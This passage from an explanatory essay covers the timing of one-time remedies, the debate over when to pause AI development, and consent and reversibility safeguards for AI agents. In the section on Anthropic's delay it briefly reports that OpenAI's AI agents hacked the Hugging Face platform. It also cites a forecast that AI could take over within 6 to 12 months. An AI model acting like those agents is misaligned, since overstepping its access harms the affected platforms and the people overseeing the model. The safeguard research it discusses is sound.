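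How people use a free pastry is a poor guide to how they handle bankruptcy or engine failure, but these experiments suggest that rising standards are another sign of hoarding. A holder's standards should fall as a deadline approaches, as they did in the six-roll example. If a holder said last month that stakes of 60 would be enough, and now turns down an occasion with stakes of 60, an assistant should ask what has changed. There may be a good reason, such as news of a worse problem on the way. If the only reason is that they have already saved the remedy this long, they should probably use it.

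## Allowing for how other people react, with the dispute over pausing AI

The thresholds calculated so far leave out how other people react. A supplier, an employer or an enemy may behave differently once the holder has used a remedy against them, or while they know that the holder still could. Engine failure doesn't raise this problem, because an engine is no more likely to fail when the plane has no parachute.

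An unused remedy can deter people. Suppose a shop's contract lets it refuse to pay for one late delivery a year. While the shop still has this right, the supplier is late with 10% of deliveries, and afterwards with 30%. Each late delivery loses the shop $400 in sales, and five more deliveries are due this year. Keeping the right is then worth

5 × (0.3 − 0.1) × $400 = $400,

even if the shop never uses it. If refusing to pay today would save only $300, the shop should put up with the delay. But this works only while the supplier believes the threat. If it learns that the shop's purchasing agent never refuses payment over a loss of less than $1,000, it has no reason to avoid smaller delays. A holder who hoards a deterrent for long enough may find that it no longer deters anyone.

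An opponent can also take the remedy away. If the supplier will probably insist on dropping the clause at next month's contract renewal, the right has low persistence, and the shop should be willing to use it when less is at stake.

Finally, using a remedy can make the next use harder or easier. A strike drains a union's funds, so another one soon afterwards is harder to sustain. But striking also gives the organisers practice, and if they win, members may be more willing to strike again.

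### Surprise, and a game with a die

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) studied resources such as cracked codes, double agents and new weapons. Using one of them risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or wait for a more important event. During the Second World War, Britain could read many encrypted German messages, but acting on them might have prompted Germany to change its codes. Axelrod mentions a claim that Britain let an air raid on Coventry succeed to protect the secret, though some historians dispute this.

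He illustrated the timing problem with a die game, and his figures match the following rules. On each roll, the player either uses the resource, which wins twice the number rolled in dollars and ends the game, or saves it, pays the number rolled in dollars and rolls again. Using it on the first roll is worth $7 on average. Waiting for at least a 2 is worth $7.80, for at least a 3 $8.25, for at least a 4 $8, and for at least a 5 $6. A player who waits for a 6 loses $3 on average because the payments add up.

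The best policy is therefore to wait for a 3 or higher. A player who does so passes up an average of half a roll, at $1.50 a time, before winning an average of $9.

Nobody reacts in this game. The best policy changes if an opponent does:

| What the opponent does | Use it on | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 or more | $8.25 |
| Holds back while the resource is unused, so saving it costs half as much | 4 or more | $9.00 |
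| Has a 25% chance of removing the resource each time the player saves it | 2 or more | $7.43 |
| Has a 25% chance of removing it after every roll, whether or not the player used it | anything | $28.00 |

The threshold for using the resource is higher when holding it deters the opponent and lower when the opponent might remove it. In the last row, the player can use the resource repeatedly until the opponent removes it, so they have no reason to save it.

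The threat of removal matters most when occasions to use a resource are rare. Suppose an enemy has a 20% chance each year of changing a code that the holder has cracked. If occasions to use the code come every three months, there is a 95% chance that it will still work at the next one. If they come every three years, the chance is 51%. Axelrod points out that this can give a country reason to exploit such a resource in peacetime, even though saving it for a war might seem natural.

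The problem gets worse when each side can act first. Suppose two feuding business partners can each freeze their joint account. A partner who freezes it first loses 20, and one who waits until the other freezes it loses 100. A partner who thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will freeze it should wait, but one who thinks the chance is above 20% should freeze it now. Each knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a small rise in one partner's suspicion gives the other more reason to act. Economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether fears could compound like this between two rational players.

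Sometimes the two sides can agree on a process that removes the temptation. Axelrod's example is a treaty under which armies withdraw in stages. If the stages are about equally important, neither side is ever better off breaking the treaty.

He also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about their opponents just when the stakes are high. An opponent who saves surprises for important occasions will behave predictably the rest of the time, so a long record of predictable behaviour is weak evidence about what they will do in a crisis.

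### Saving a pause for the most dangerous period

All three reactions matter in a dispute about when to pause AI development. In a pause, one company, one country or the whole world would temporarily stop building more capable systems. No rule limits how often anyone can pause, but people who treat a pause as a one-time remedy expect things such as political support or a company's lead over its rivals to run out.

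The AI researcher Tom Davidson says he has normally thought of people as having "limited chips" to spend on pausing. He guesses that a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help solve the problems people would be pausing to work on. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He calls this view tentative and supports efforts to make a pause more achievable.

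In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that pausing in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying how to align them felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

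A company's lead is the clearest example of a limited stock. A company that is six months ahead and stops for four has two months left, and it can't use the same four months again when its models are more dangerous. *Slowing AI*, an online analysis of this trade-off, calls this burning a lead. It argues that, apart from this, slowing AI now mostly doesn't make it harder to slow AI later, because policies that slow dangerous AI would make similar policies more likely. How much of the lead is lost depends on the method. A temporary ban on the largest training runs lets smaller companies catch up, while making computing power more expensive slows everyone by roughly the same amount and preserves the lead.

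### Whether a first pause makes a second likelier

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, argued in 2026 that a first pause would greatly increase the chance of a second. She thinks a major obstacle is that people believe a pause is impossible, and that pausing once would show them otherwise. It would also create mechanisms for pausing and give people practice before pausing matters most. In her view, the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to change its course, and might push harder after seeing institutions act.

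She also doubts that anyone can pause at the last possible moment. Stopping takes time, and development continues in the meantime. Nobody can tell exactly how dangerous the newest models are, so waiting until everyone is confident of the danger means starting the pause very late.

Much of this disagreement is about two probabilities from the threshold formula: the chance that a pause will be available later if nobody uses it now (*P*), and the chance if people do (*S*). Suppose, following Davidson's guess, that a pause now would gain 10 and a pause in the most dangerous period would gain 100. Pausing now is worth 10 + 100*S*, and waiting is worth 100*P*. Some illustrative values are:

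| *P* | *S* | Value of pausing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30 | 60 |
| 30% | 25% | 35 | 30 |
| 30% | 40% | 50 | 30 |

Waiting is better only if pausing now would reduce the chance of a later pause by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who wants to save the pause therefore has to believe that the situation resembles the first row. Showing that a later pause would do ten times as much good isn't enough, because that is true in the second row, where pausing now is still right.

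Grace argues that the world looks like the third row. If *S* is at least as high as *P*, the threshold disappears, and any pause that does more good than harm is worth making now. Even if she is right, an early pause could be a mistake if it did net harm by delaying useful medicines or putting a less careful company in the lead. It would then have to raise the chance of a later pause enough to make up for that harm.

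Her point about stopping distances is a reason to think that *P* is low. International agreements often take years to negotiate, so a government that plans to pause in two years but does nothing until then may be unable to.

But governments can prepare for a pause without starting one. They could work out how to verify that companies have stopped training, and who would have the authority to order a pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on such tools. *Pacing the Frontier* says that society may need "the option to buy time" and currently lacks the means to do so. Such preparation would raise both *P* and *S*, so it is a good idea on either view and does little to settle when to pause.

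Davidson accepts that an early pause might make a later one more likely, but worries that it could make one less likely. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from pausing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. If people paused and saw no concrete benefit, they might refuse to do it again. A pause that hurt the economy, with no disaster to justify it, could even turn the public against other safety measures.

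So *S* depends on what people do with the first pause. Suppose the chance of a later pause is 50% if the first one looks useful, 10% if it looks pointless, and 30% if people wait instead. With the same gains of 10 and 100, pausing now is better if the pause has more than a 25% chance of looking useful. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Still, the example suggests that anyone proposing an early pause should first say what researchers would do with the time and how outsiders could tell that it had helped.

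The length of the pause also matters. If there is only enough support for a few months, people have to choose those months carefully. If a first pause could last until researchers had made AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy, later systems would be more help during a second pause, so pausing early could make a later pause more valuable as well as more likely.

### Pausing only when a model fails a test

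A conditional pause avoids choosing a date. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer would pause certain research and development, and other developers would pause related work once notified. They would analyse the capabilities, take precautions, and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. This process would repeat each time a model fails, so pausing once would not prevent developers from pausing again.

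Deciding in advance when to pause is like a pilot deciding before take-off when to fire the parachute. It addresses several of Davidson's concerns, because the pause comes when researchers have stronger models to study and a specific danger to work on. If every developer stops, the leader keeps its lead. Supporters also expect less opposition, since nobody has to give up anything today and most people can agree not to build a very dangerous system.

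It is difficult to know when a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. A test that misses the danger leads people to save the remedy for too long, and one that repeatedly stops work over harmless abilities could discredit the scheme. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants governments to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against relying on this because the science of risk assessment is too undeveloped to avoid contested judgment calls. He supports giving governments the power to block models, but prefers to limit the computing power that companies can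 use for AI research.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He also said the delay was not a response to an incident. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

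This was not a pause in AI development, and Amodei does not call it one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set Anthropic back a full six weeks, the company would lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 11% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

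The delay probably used up much less of Anthropic's lead, because research continued. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If that is roughly right, the delay gained little time and used up little of that lead. It may still have been useful, because better security could prevent a theft of the weights whether or not it slows anything down, and the model doesn't measure that benefit.

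A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of training and planned to spend the time refining those models anyway. The announcement alone can't rule this out. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models' capabilities to safety projects. That move sacrifices capabilities work, so it is harder to explain as a convenient gap in the schedule.

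The delay provides little evidence about whether one pause leads to another. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) mentions an earlier two-week training pause at OpenAI, which the company described in August after its AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's longer delay three months later is what Grace would predict. But Amodei's September essay gives two other reasons for slowing down, faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident itself, and these could have led Anthropic to delay even if OpenAI had never paused. An extension in January, or similar delays at other companies that cited Anthropic's, would be better evidence for Grace's view.

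Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period, which it can repeat with every model. For 14 days after developing a new frontier model, it will not use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland welcomes the 14-day version partly as practice, which is one of the benefits Grace expects from an early pause.

The estimated effects are larger than those of the training delay, provided that companies keep the waiting period up throughout the coming acceleration in AI research:

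| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the longer period's effects are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, at 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day one. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Even the longest of these delays is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

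### How long there is left to save a pause

Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, no company or country can save up enough lead to do it alone, however carefully it times its pause. An early pause would instead signal to China that the United States was serious and help the two countries negotiate a longer slowdown. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

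The first pause in this plan is valuable largely because of how another country might react. Amodei objects because he fears that rivals would react by using the time to get ahead. Nobody can tell from a six-week delay at one company which reaction is more likely.

The case for saving a pause also weakens as the dangerous period approaches. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many people doubt such forecasts, but anyone who accepts Christiano's and has been saving a pause for the most dangerous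 period should want to use it now, even if they think there will be only one.

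## Getting the holder's consent and making the single attempt

The remedy belongs to the holder, however carefully an assistant works out the timing, and the holder may know things the assistant doesn't. American courts faced a similar problem with prisoners who had no lawyer and did not know they were using up a one-time remedy.

### The duty to warn

In 1994, Hernan Castro, a federal prisoner representing himself, asked for a new trial on a drug charge. The government replied that his claims belonged in a federal challenge to his sentence, the kind of motion Michael Bowe filed. The district court treated the filing as both kinds of motion and denied it. In 1997, Castro filed a motion that he himself called a challenge to his sentence, with a new claim that his lawyer had been ineffective. The lower courts counted the 1994 filing as his first challenge and dismissed the 1997 motion as his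 second.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that result in *Castro v. United States* (2003). Before a court treats such a filing as a prisoner's first challenge, it must tell him that it intends to, warn him that later challenges will face the limit on repeat motions, and let him withdraw the filing or add every claim he believes he has. If the court doesn't do this, the filing doesn't count as his first. The government argued that Castro should have appealed the relabelling in 1994. The justices answered that a prisoner who gets no warning can't make an informed decision about whether to appeal.

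The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that ruled against Castro, had only urged judges to give such warnings. By 2023, it was describing them as a "categorical and mandatory" rule. In a 1998 passage quoted in a case on FindLaw, another appeals court wrote that an unwarned prisoner loses "a future opportunity to have a well-justified grievance adjudicated". An unused first motion is worth saving because it preserves that opportunity.

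*Castro* requires a court to warn a prisoner only when the court relabels his filing. If an AI assistant helps him write a motion and titles it correctly, *Castro* doesn't require a warning, so a prisoner whose assistant drafts well depends more on the assistant to warn him.

Castro also got his first challenge back because nobody had warned him. A bank customer can't expect the bank to restore the year's only fee refund if an assistant claims it without explaining the limit, so the assistant has to explain the limit before making the claim.

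### What to tell the holder

The *Castro* warnings cover finality and the restrictions that follow, but not the filing deadline. A prisoner who withdraws his motion to look for more claims could miss that deadline. An assistant should therefore also tell the holder about the deadline and any alternatives that would leave the remedy unused.

The agent should also tell the holder what it doesn't know. OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty among the ways its models can limit the harm from their mistakes. For a one-time remedy, the most important doubts to mention are those that could change the holder's decision, such as whether a failed attempt counts as the one use.

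Here is a notice for a student who has asked an assistant to "sort out" an exam mark, under invented university rules:

> You can appeal this mark only once. If I submit the appeal, you can't withdraw it, add to it or appeal again, and the examiners may lower your mark as well as raise it. Afterwards, you could complain to the ombudsman about how the university handled the appeal, but the ombudsman can't change the mark. You could first ask the department to check that it added up your marks correctly. That is free, takes about two days and doesn't count as an appeal. The deadline for appealing is Friday at 5 p.m. I don't know whether asking for a check extends it, because the handbook doesn't cover this. I suggest asking for the check today and deciding about the appeal on Thursday. My draft appeal covers only question 4. Did you notice any other problems with the marking? If I can't reach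 you on Friday, should I submit the appeal or let the deadline pass?

The question about other problems has the same purpose as Castro's chance to amend. The notice also includes a recommendation, because a student given only facts would have to work out the timing alone.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Castro*, objected that the new procedure did not let a prisoner insist on a ruling on the motion he had actually filed. Assistants can make the same mistake. If the student asks for a polite email to the examiner, the assistant may suggest a formal appeal, but it should still write the email if she still wants it.

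### Deciding when to ask

An agent that can trigger remedies itself also has to decide which actions need the holder's approval. It should ask when the chance that it has misjudged what the holder wants, multiplied by the loss from acting on the mistake, is greater than the burden of the question on the holder. Suppose the chance is 10% and the burden is 1. If acting wrongly would waste a remedy worth 50, the expected loss is 5 and the agent should ask. If it would only mean undoing an edit, a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.2 and the agent should go ahead.

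Anthropic's published rules for its Claude models leave much of this to the model's judgment. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It can voice concerns but should generally follow the user's wishes. For example, if a customer wants to use the year's only fee refund on a $5 fee, Claude can recommend saving it but should claim it if the customer insists. Claude should also normally assume that a live person is present, because Anthropic considers it riskier to wrongly assume that nobody is there.

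These rules, like OpenAI's instructions on when to ask, work only if the model recognises when a routine-looking step involves a decision the holder would want to make.

### Reversibility classes

Labelling tools in advance makes the agent less dependent on noticing this. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | Can anyone undo the effect? | Default for an agent |
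|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is no outside effect to undo | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step gets close enough, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Only with a person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | No | Act only with explicit authorisation |

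Of the 536 tools given draft labels, 62% were R0 and 21% were R4. Any tool without a label counts as R4 unless its maker has supplied trusted hints about what it does.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see how often such a system would interrupt people. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have paused for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule of asking before every change. Both averaged about 1.6 pauses per run, so the classes didn't reduce the number of questions. The system caught all 29 identifiable attack-related actions, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but only because it treated reading web pages as a way for data to leak out.

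The labels are uncertain. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were higher.

### Small changes that use up a right

A bigger problem for one-time remedies is that these classes are mainly about restoring an earlier state, and a call can use up a right while changing very little data. In Tau-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers, when an agent exchanges items from a delivered order, the software changes the order's status and adds four fields to its record. Under the shop's rules, the customer then can't make another exchange on that order.

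Hints from a tool's maker can easily fail to show that using the tool uses up a one-time remedy. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts a tool in R1 if trusted hints describe it as non-destructive and confined to its own system, and it adds no question for R1. A tool that claims a bank's yearly fee refund could fit that description, since it adds a record and deletes nothing. Even if the agent could erase the record, the bank would not have to offer a second refund.

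Their definitions allow a better answer because a call's most serious effect determines its class. Someone who counted the lost refund as an effect would probably choose R3 or R4. To make such a loss harder to overlook, a tool's description should state any right that a call uses up, how many uses are left and when the right returns.

The pre-approved budget in R2 is also useful for remedies that become available again, even those in a higher class. A customer could authorise the agent in January to claim the refund for any fee above $30, which would give the agent both a threshold and consent.

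### Blocking whatever cannot be undone

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a change can be undone before the agent makes it. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed. The software then looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks the agent's call if that score is below 0.80. A sequence with two steps scoring 0.99 and 0.86 would pass, but adding a step that scores 0 would lower the sequence's score to 0.

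POLAR can recognise that a tool call would use up a right if somebody has recorded in the list that the tool irreversibly consumes it. But the score is then 0, and the version that Kang and colleagues mainly tested always blocks the call. An agent with this safeguard would never use a one-time remedy listed this way, however high the stakes.

The test results show a similar problem. Kang and colleagues tested six models in three customer-service settings, and average scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations. A small Qwen model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while a larger one's fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. In retail, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges, which the customers may have wanted.

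Even the airline gains may not come from the search for a way to undo changes, because blocking a weak agent's actions can raise the score by itself. A version that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, about the same as the full version's 0.080 in a comparable run.

POLAR can also request consent instead of blocking a call. In that mode, it searches the customer's recent messages for words of agreement and approves the call if it finds them. Kang and colleagues have not validated this method, and a customer who said "yes" to a different question might appear to have agreed. Consent to use a remedy should refer to that remedy and come after the warning.

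### Limiting the number of questions

People who get too many requests for approval may stop reading them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested limits of one to three questions per task with eight models. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions on average. Each question counted as 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was avoidable, such as when the agent could have looked up the answer. The limits reduced the attention used by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score without limits.

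When the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13%, with little further loss of score. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention from their questions as any other model. A strong model may therefore need only a few questions, but it still has to save one for the decision that matters.

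Once an agent reaches its limit on questions, it carries on without asking, so one that had used up its questions on shirt sizes could then use the customer's only exchange without permission. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that the shop's policy requires, but a language model decides which requests are exempt, and its decisions matched human labels 91% of the time. Developers should therefore build the confirmation into any tool that uses a one-time remedy, so that the agent can't call the tool without it.

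### Preparing the one permitted call

Tau-bench's retail rules also show why an agent has to prepare before asking for consent. The agent can change the items in a pending order only once, and must first collect every change into a list. A customer who swaps a blue shirt for a red one can no longer have the agent change the items again or cancel the order, but the rules don't require the agent to mention the loss of cancellation.

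In one test, a customer wanted to exchange a couple of items from a delivered order. An agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, exchanged the first item and then couldn't exchange the second. The customer had approved the first exchange without knowing it would be the only one, so the agent didn't have informed consent to use up the remedy.

The exchange tool checks that the new item is available and that a gift card can cover any difference in price. If either check fails, it returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. But if the agent picks the wrong lamp and that lamp is in stock, the exchange goes through, so the agent should first check the details of the call against what the customer wants.

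*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much mistakes at such steps matter by comparing agents' actions in tau-bench with a correct solution and counting the calls they had added or left out. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each additional mismatch in state-changing calls was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% for calls that only looked things up. If an agent would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, one mismatch in state-changing calls would lower that to about 14%, and one in lookup calls would lower it to about 76%.

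Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Tau-bench scores success largely by the final state of the database, so an extra cancellation usually causes failure, while an extra search does not. But a customer would also consider a wrongly cancelled booking a failure. State-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of the steps, so it is practical for an agent to check them carefully.

SABER adds a reminder of the relevant rules before each of these calls and has a model describe the call in plain language for the user to confirm. On a corrected set of airline tasks, a Qwen model's success rate rose from 58% to 68% with the reminder, 69% with confirmation and 79% with both. On retail tasks, either one alone raised it from 67% to about 81%, but both together raised it only to 78%. The benefit was smaller or absent for stronger models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on the corrected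 retail tasks.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks because some of the official answers broke the airline's rules. One answer cancelled a customer's booking without first checking that it was eligible or that the customer agreed, so the test would have penalised an agent for correctly making those checks.

Before using a one-time remedy, the agent should prepare as much as it can with read-only calls, ask the holder for anything missing, and get the holder's approval of exactly what it will submit. If the connection fails during submission, the agent should find out whether the attempt went through before trying again. The first attempt may have succeeded, and a second could replace a good application with an error or count as a prohibited repeat.

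### When the holder cannot be reached

Suppose it is Friday afternoon, the student never answers the notice, the check found no error, and the appeal expires at 5 p.m. The appeal's saving value is zero because it can't be used after the deadline. If it has a 40% chance of adding 10 marks and a 20% chance of removing 10, submitting it gains 2 marks on average, so the threshold rule favours submitting it.

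But the student may need her current mark to keep a scholarship. Suppose that submitting the appeal is worth 2 to her if she doesn't need the mark and −8 if she does. The agent should submit the appeal only if it is more than 80% sure that she doesn't need the mark, and her silence doesn't make that more likely.

Before guessing what the student would want, the agent should phone as well as email her, contact anyone she has authorised to decide for her, and ask the exams office for an extension. If these fail, it should let the appeal lapse, because she never agreed to risk her mark. If an appeal were free and could only raise her mark, the agent should submit it, because she asked for this kind of help and would be no worse off than if the deadline had passed.

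The safeguards described above would handle these two cases badly. POLAR's blocking mode and the default for R4 would let even the harmless appeal expire. An agent that had used up its question budget might submit the risky one. SABER needs someone to confirm the call, a limitation Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge.

An agent has less reason to act alone when the deadline applies to one use of the remedy rather than to the remedy itself. Suppose a customer has until tonight to claim a refund of a $40 fee, but the right to one refund lasts all year and is worth $25 if saved. If the agent can't reach the customer and does nothing, the expected loss is $15 rather than $40, because the customer can still use the refund on another fee.

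It is better to settle this in advance, as the last question in the student's notice tries to do. If there is a 10% chance that she can't be reached on Friday, and her instructions would then save her 5 marks, asking the question gains her half a mark on average and takes her a few seconds to answer. She can include conditions in her answer, such as "Submit it if the check finds nothing and I haven't replied by 3 p.m." That would leave the agent two hours to deal with any website failure.

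## Why trained agents use remedies at the wrong time

An agent with the holder's consent and a flawless application can still choose the wrong time to use a remedy, often because of its training. Developers reward agents for what happens during training, but the value of saving a remedy depends on later events that training may never include.

### Two meanings of "greedy"

A greedy agent takes whichever action has the highest score. In reinforcement learning, this can be a mistake or the best possible policy, depending on what the score measures. If r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, the myopic rule is

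choose the action with the largest r(s, a).

The other rule uses the action's long-run value,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the most the agent can expect to gain from there on. The rule is then

choose the action with the largest Q(s, a).

If the values are correct, no policy does better.

Suppose an agent's only remedy would gain 30 if used now, and a need worth 100 is certain to arrive in twenty steps. An agent following the myopic rule compares 30 with 0 and uses the remedy at once. An agent following the long-run rule without discounting compares 30 with 100 and saves the remedy until the need arrives. Both agents are greedy, so calling an agent greedy doesn't establish whether it times its remedies badly.

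The myopic rule also ignores what the agent could learn by waiting. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents that can pay for help with a task. An agent that works a little longer may find that it doesn't need the help.

In practice, agents have to use learned estimates of long-run values, and these can be wrong. If waiting is worth more than 30 but an agent has learned to value it at 20, the agent will mistakenly use the remedy for a gain of 30, even though it applies the long-run rule perfectly.

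### How training distorts the value of saving

Steep discounting is the simplest cause. At a discount factor of 0.9, a need worth 100 that is twenty steps ahead counts as only 12, so the agent uses the remedy now on a need worth 30. At 0.99 the later need counts as 82, and the agent saves the remedy. Developers often choose a factor below 1 because it makes learning easier, whether or not the remedy is likely to disappear. Shorter steps also make the discounting steeper over the same period of time. A software agent might take 500 steps in an afternoon, and at 0.99 a need worth 100 that is 500 steps ahead counts as less than 1.

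Training episodes also end, and later rewards don't count. If every episode ends before a more serious problem arises, saving the remedy gains nothing, so the agent learns to use it on a lesser one. This is the right policy for the episode. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), language-model agents sharing a simulated fishery kept it productive until near the end of a 120-round game, then took nearly all the fish in one round. They knew when the game would end, so leaving fish would have gained them nothing, but the same habit would be ruinous in a fishery that stays open.

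Rewarding an agent only for its present task has a similar effect, even if it keeps working for the same holder. Suppose a customer-service agent scores 1 for each complaint it resolves. It claims the bank's one refund per year for a $5 fee and scores 1. When a $40 fee arrives later that year, the refund is already used, but the new complaint is a separate task, so the earlier score doesn't change. Putting both complaints in one episode wouldn't be enough if each still scored 1, because the agent would have no reason to prefer the larger refund.

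All three of these causes lead to premature use. Leaving rare emergencies out of training can lead to either premature use or hoarding. If an emergency occurs in one episode in 1,000, an agent trained on 500 episodes has a 61% chance of never encountering one. When the remedy also helps with ordinary problems, the agent learns to use it on those. An emergency stop at an industrial plant, however, has no ordinary use. Whenever the agent tries it in training, the plant loses production for no benefit, so the agent learns never to use it, even in a real emergency.

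Random exploration makes the problem worse. An agent with a 10% chance of using its remedy at each step has only a 12% chance of still having it after twenty steps, so it rarely learns how useful the remedy is when it is needed. This may partly explain why the simulated car of Wang, Pan and colleagues used up its goods low on the slope.

The last cause is that the agent's state has no record of the remedy. As the two-day example showed, an agent that can't tell whether it still has the remedy behaves myopically. A language-model agent can lose the record if its notes leave out an earlier use or if that use happened in another conversation, and it will then tend to use the remedy too readily. If the agent never learned that the holder has a remedy, it hoards the remedy instead.

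### A game-playing agent that learned to save

Developers can avoid these problems, at least in a game. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, SpireZero, to play *Slay the Spire 2*. The player builds a deck of cards, fights through three acts and collects potions that each work once. The agent could see which potions it held, and its training used no discounting. It earned a reward for winning the whole game and smaller ones for climbing each floor and beating each act's boss. A version rewarded only for wins played equally well. Every full game ends with two boss fights in a row, so training regularly included the most dangerous fights.

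The researchers estimated how much the agent valued a potion by comparing the change in its estimate of the game's outcome over each fight with the health it lost and the potions it used. The amount of health it would give up for one potion rose by more than half from the first act to the third. In the six-roll example, the threshold falls towards the end because the last roll is no more important than the first, but later fights in this game are harder, so it makes sense for the agent to value potions more as the game goes on. This increase doesn't prove that the agent times its potions well, because health may also be worth more in some acts than others, and the study did not compare the agent's potion use with the best possible use.

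SpireZero's choice of cards shows how hoarding can begin. One version of the agent took a card called Forgotten Ritual three times out of four. After a game update made the card harder to use, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. When the researchers restored the original rule and offered the card 156 times, the agent never took it. It needed another 400 to 500 million decisions of training to return to about half its original rate.

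An agent that learns only from what it tries can't discover that an option it has abandoned is useful again. Forced practice may help. When the researchers made an agent take a family of related cards in half of its training games, it began to choose them on its own in the other half. Adding a card to a deck is different from using a one-time remedy, but an agent could also abandon a type of appeal that failed repeatedly under old rules and not discover that it works under new ones.

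The agent also had trouble with preparation. Under the new rule, Forgotten Ritual worked only if the player had first removed another card from the fight. SpireZero seldom removed one itself, but it often played Forgotten Ritual after the researchers had removed one for it. An agent with this weakness might file an appeal when the evidence is ready, but never collect the evidence itself.

Evidence on how language-model agents use such items is much thinner. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes one agent that had already drunk its potion and had 42 of its 110 health points left when a second wave of bandits arrived. It finished the fight with 5 points, and on its second attempt it finished with 79. The agent may have drunk the potion too early on its first attempt, but it might also have needed it to survive the first wave.

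### Language models that stop exploring

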